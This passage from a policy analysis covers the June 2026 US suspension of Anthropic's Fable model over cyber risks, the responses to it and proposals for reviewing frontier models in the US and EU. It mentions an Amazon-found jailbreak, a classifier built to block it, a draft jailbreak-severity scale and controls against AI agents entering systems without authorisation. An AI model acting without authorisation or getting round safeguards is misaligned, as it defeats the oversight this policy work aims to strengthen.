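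The signatories' broader argument was less consistent. They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Cybersecurity Dive, yet in the same letter they called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If other models were nearly as good, defenders lost little by switching to them for a few weeks. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the start-up Embroidery, said the letter contradicted itself. He also noted that most defenders would still lack Mythos's cyber abilities if the order were lifted, because Anthropic reserved them for Glasswing's members. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down a danger they had earlier publicised.

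### GLM-5.2 and the approved customers

On 16 June, four days after the order, Z.ai published GLM-5.2. Lutnick's letter could not stop a Beijing company from putting weights online, so anyone could download a model with roughly the cyber skills that Opus 4.6 had in February. The order still had some effect on attackers, because CAISI rated GLM-5.2 well below the strongest American models. But it applied equally to honest users, and those locked out of Fable also had to use a weaker model.

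The government partly reversed itself on Friday 26 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Lutnick's new letter credits Anthropic with significant progress on the risks and lets it release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, compared with about 200 organisations that had access to Mythos before. Foreign partners and the public had to wait, so the version with fewer safeguards was in use while the version with more safeguards remained unavailable. This makes sense if the government trusted the approved users more than the safeguards.

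A few hours earlier, OpenAI had announced that, at the government's request, GPT-5.6 Sol would at first go only to customers the administration had approved. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reported that there were roughly 20 of these customers and that OpenAI did not name them. The company said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross its own risk threshold. It accepted a phased release because there might be risks it had not foreseen, especially when people combined the model with other tools. But it did not want government approval of customers to become "the long-term default".

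Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models, without a law or oversight (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). OpenAI had made a similar complaint in April about decisions being made centrally, but now the government was choosing who got access.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreigners. Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases,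 but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale before June, Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first two measures. The classifier and the scale were both useful, but Anthropic could have worked on either while the model was still running.

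### Developers, governments and independent bodies

These weeks offer a rare comparison of how different decision-makers behave under pressure.

| Who decides | What they know | What may bias them | How fast they act | Whom they can bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests and its customers' behaviour | Sales, reputation and, for some, plans to sell shares | Within hours, if it hosts the model | Its own customers |
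| US government | Secret intelligence, and models from several companies | Politics, and relations with particular companies | One evening to stop Fable, 18 days to restore it | Companies under US law |
| Independent body | Whatever developers or governments let it examine | Dependence on them for access and money | As soon as it gets access | Nobody, unless a law or contract gives it power |

The developer knows its model best but has the clearest financial interest in releasing it. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public weeks before the suspension, so every day offline was expensive. A government doesn't lose revenue when it blocks a model, which makes it easier to be cautious but also to ignore the harm to defenders. It may also know things that no company does, such as which hospitals a foreign army is trying to break into.

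Governments have other biases. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the two were in court. Anthropic had brought in an outside researcher, whom officials dismissed as a "radical Democrat" during the June dispute, according to Axios. No public evidence proves that the feud caused the order. The administration also restricted OpenAI, with which it had an easier relationship, which suggests that its worry about the technology was real. But it sent OpenAI a request, whereas it threatened Anthropic with prosecution, and without published criteria nobody can tell whether the difference was justified.

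Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous, and that outsiders can't verify whether either follows its own safety policy. An independent body could address this by applying one standard to every company. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviews. These shortages are real, but a government could provide both. The testers' lack of authority is harder to fix without a new law.

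A sensible rule would let the government stop a model quickly, but the order would expire within days unless independent testers confirmed that the model added a serious danger. In June, the testers could have started by running Amazon's prompts on other models, as Anthropic did. Testers might fail to confirm a real danger before a short deadline, so the order would have to last longer for biological risks, where tests take months, than for software risks. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

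None of these decision-makers could have stopped GLM-5.2 on their own. A developer controls only its own models, and American officials had no authority over Z.ai. If restrictions under one country's law outlast the lag, they therefore leave that country's defenders with weaker tools.

### American and European powers in December 2026

The US government finished its voluntary testing framework in August but kept it secret. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported on 7 August that many details of the process were confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. By mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, was calling it a licensing system in practice. It remained unclear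 which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to a body like AISI, whose tests of Mythos and GPT-5.5 are some of the best public evidence about either model.

The White House accord that six companies signed in September does not settle who may use a model. CNA reports that the signatories, who had already agreed to auditors and committees, promised on 3 December to announce by the end of the year how they would keep models from entering digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". Such controls mainly target AI agents that act without authorisation, rather than people who misuse them.

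Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. The bill would have given Anthropic a clear procedure in June, though the NSA would still decide based on evidence the public might never see.

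Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill a week after Democrats won both houses of Congress. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form new legislation would take, and incoming committee leaders were already arguing over who should handle it.

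The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Its AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to fall in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about half as many as GPT-4's. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of these models, run its own tests, and tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission did not yet have these powers when it negotiated for access to Mythos in the spring.

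The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. It covers foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, and it does not exempt open-weight models with systemic risk. But a voluntary code that accompanies the Act notes that open weights are hard to monitor after release, and encourages their developers to focus on safeguards beforehand. The Commission could order Z.ai to withdraw a model from the European market, but it could not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.
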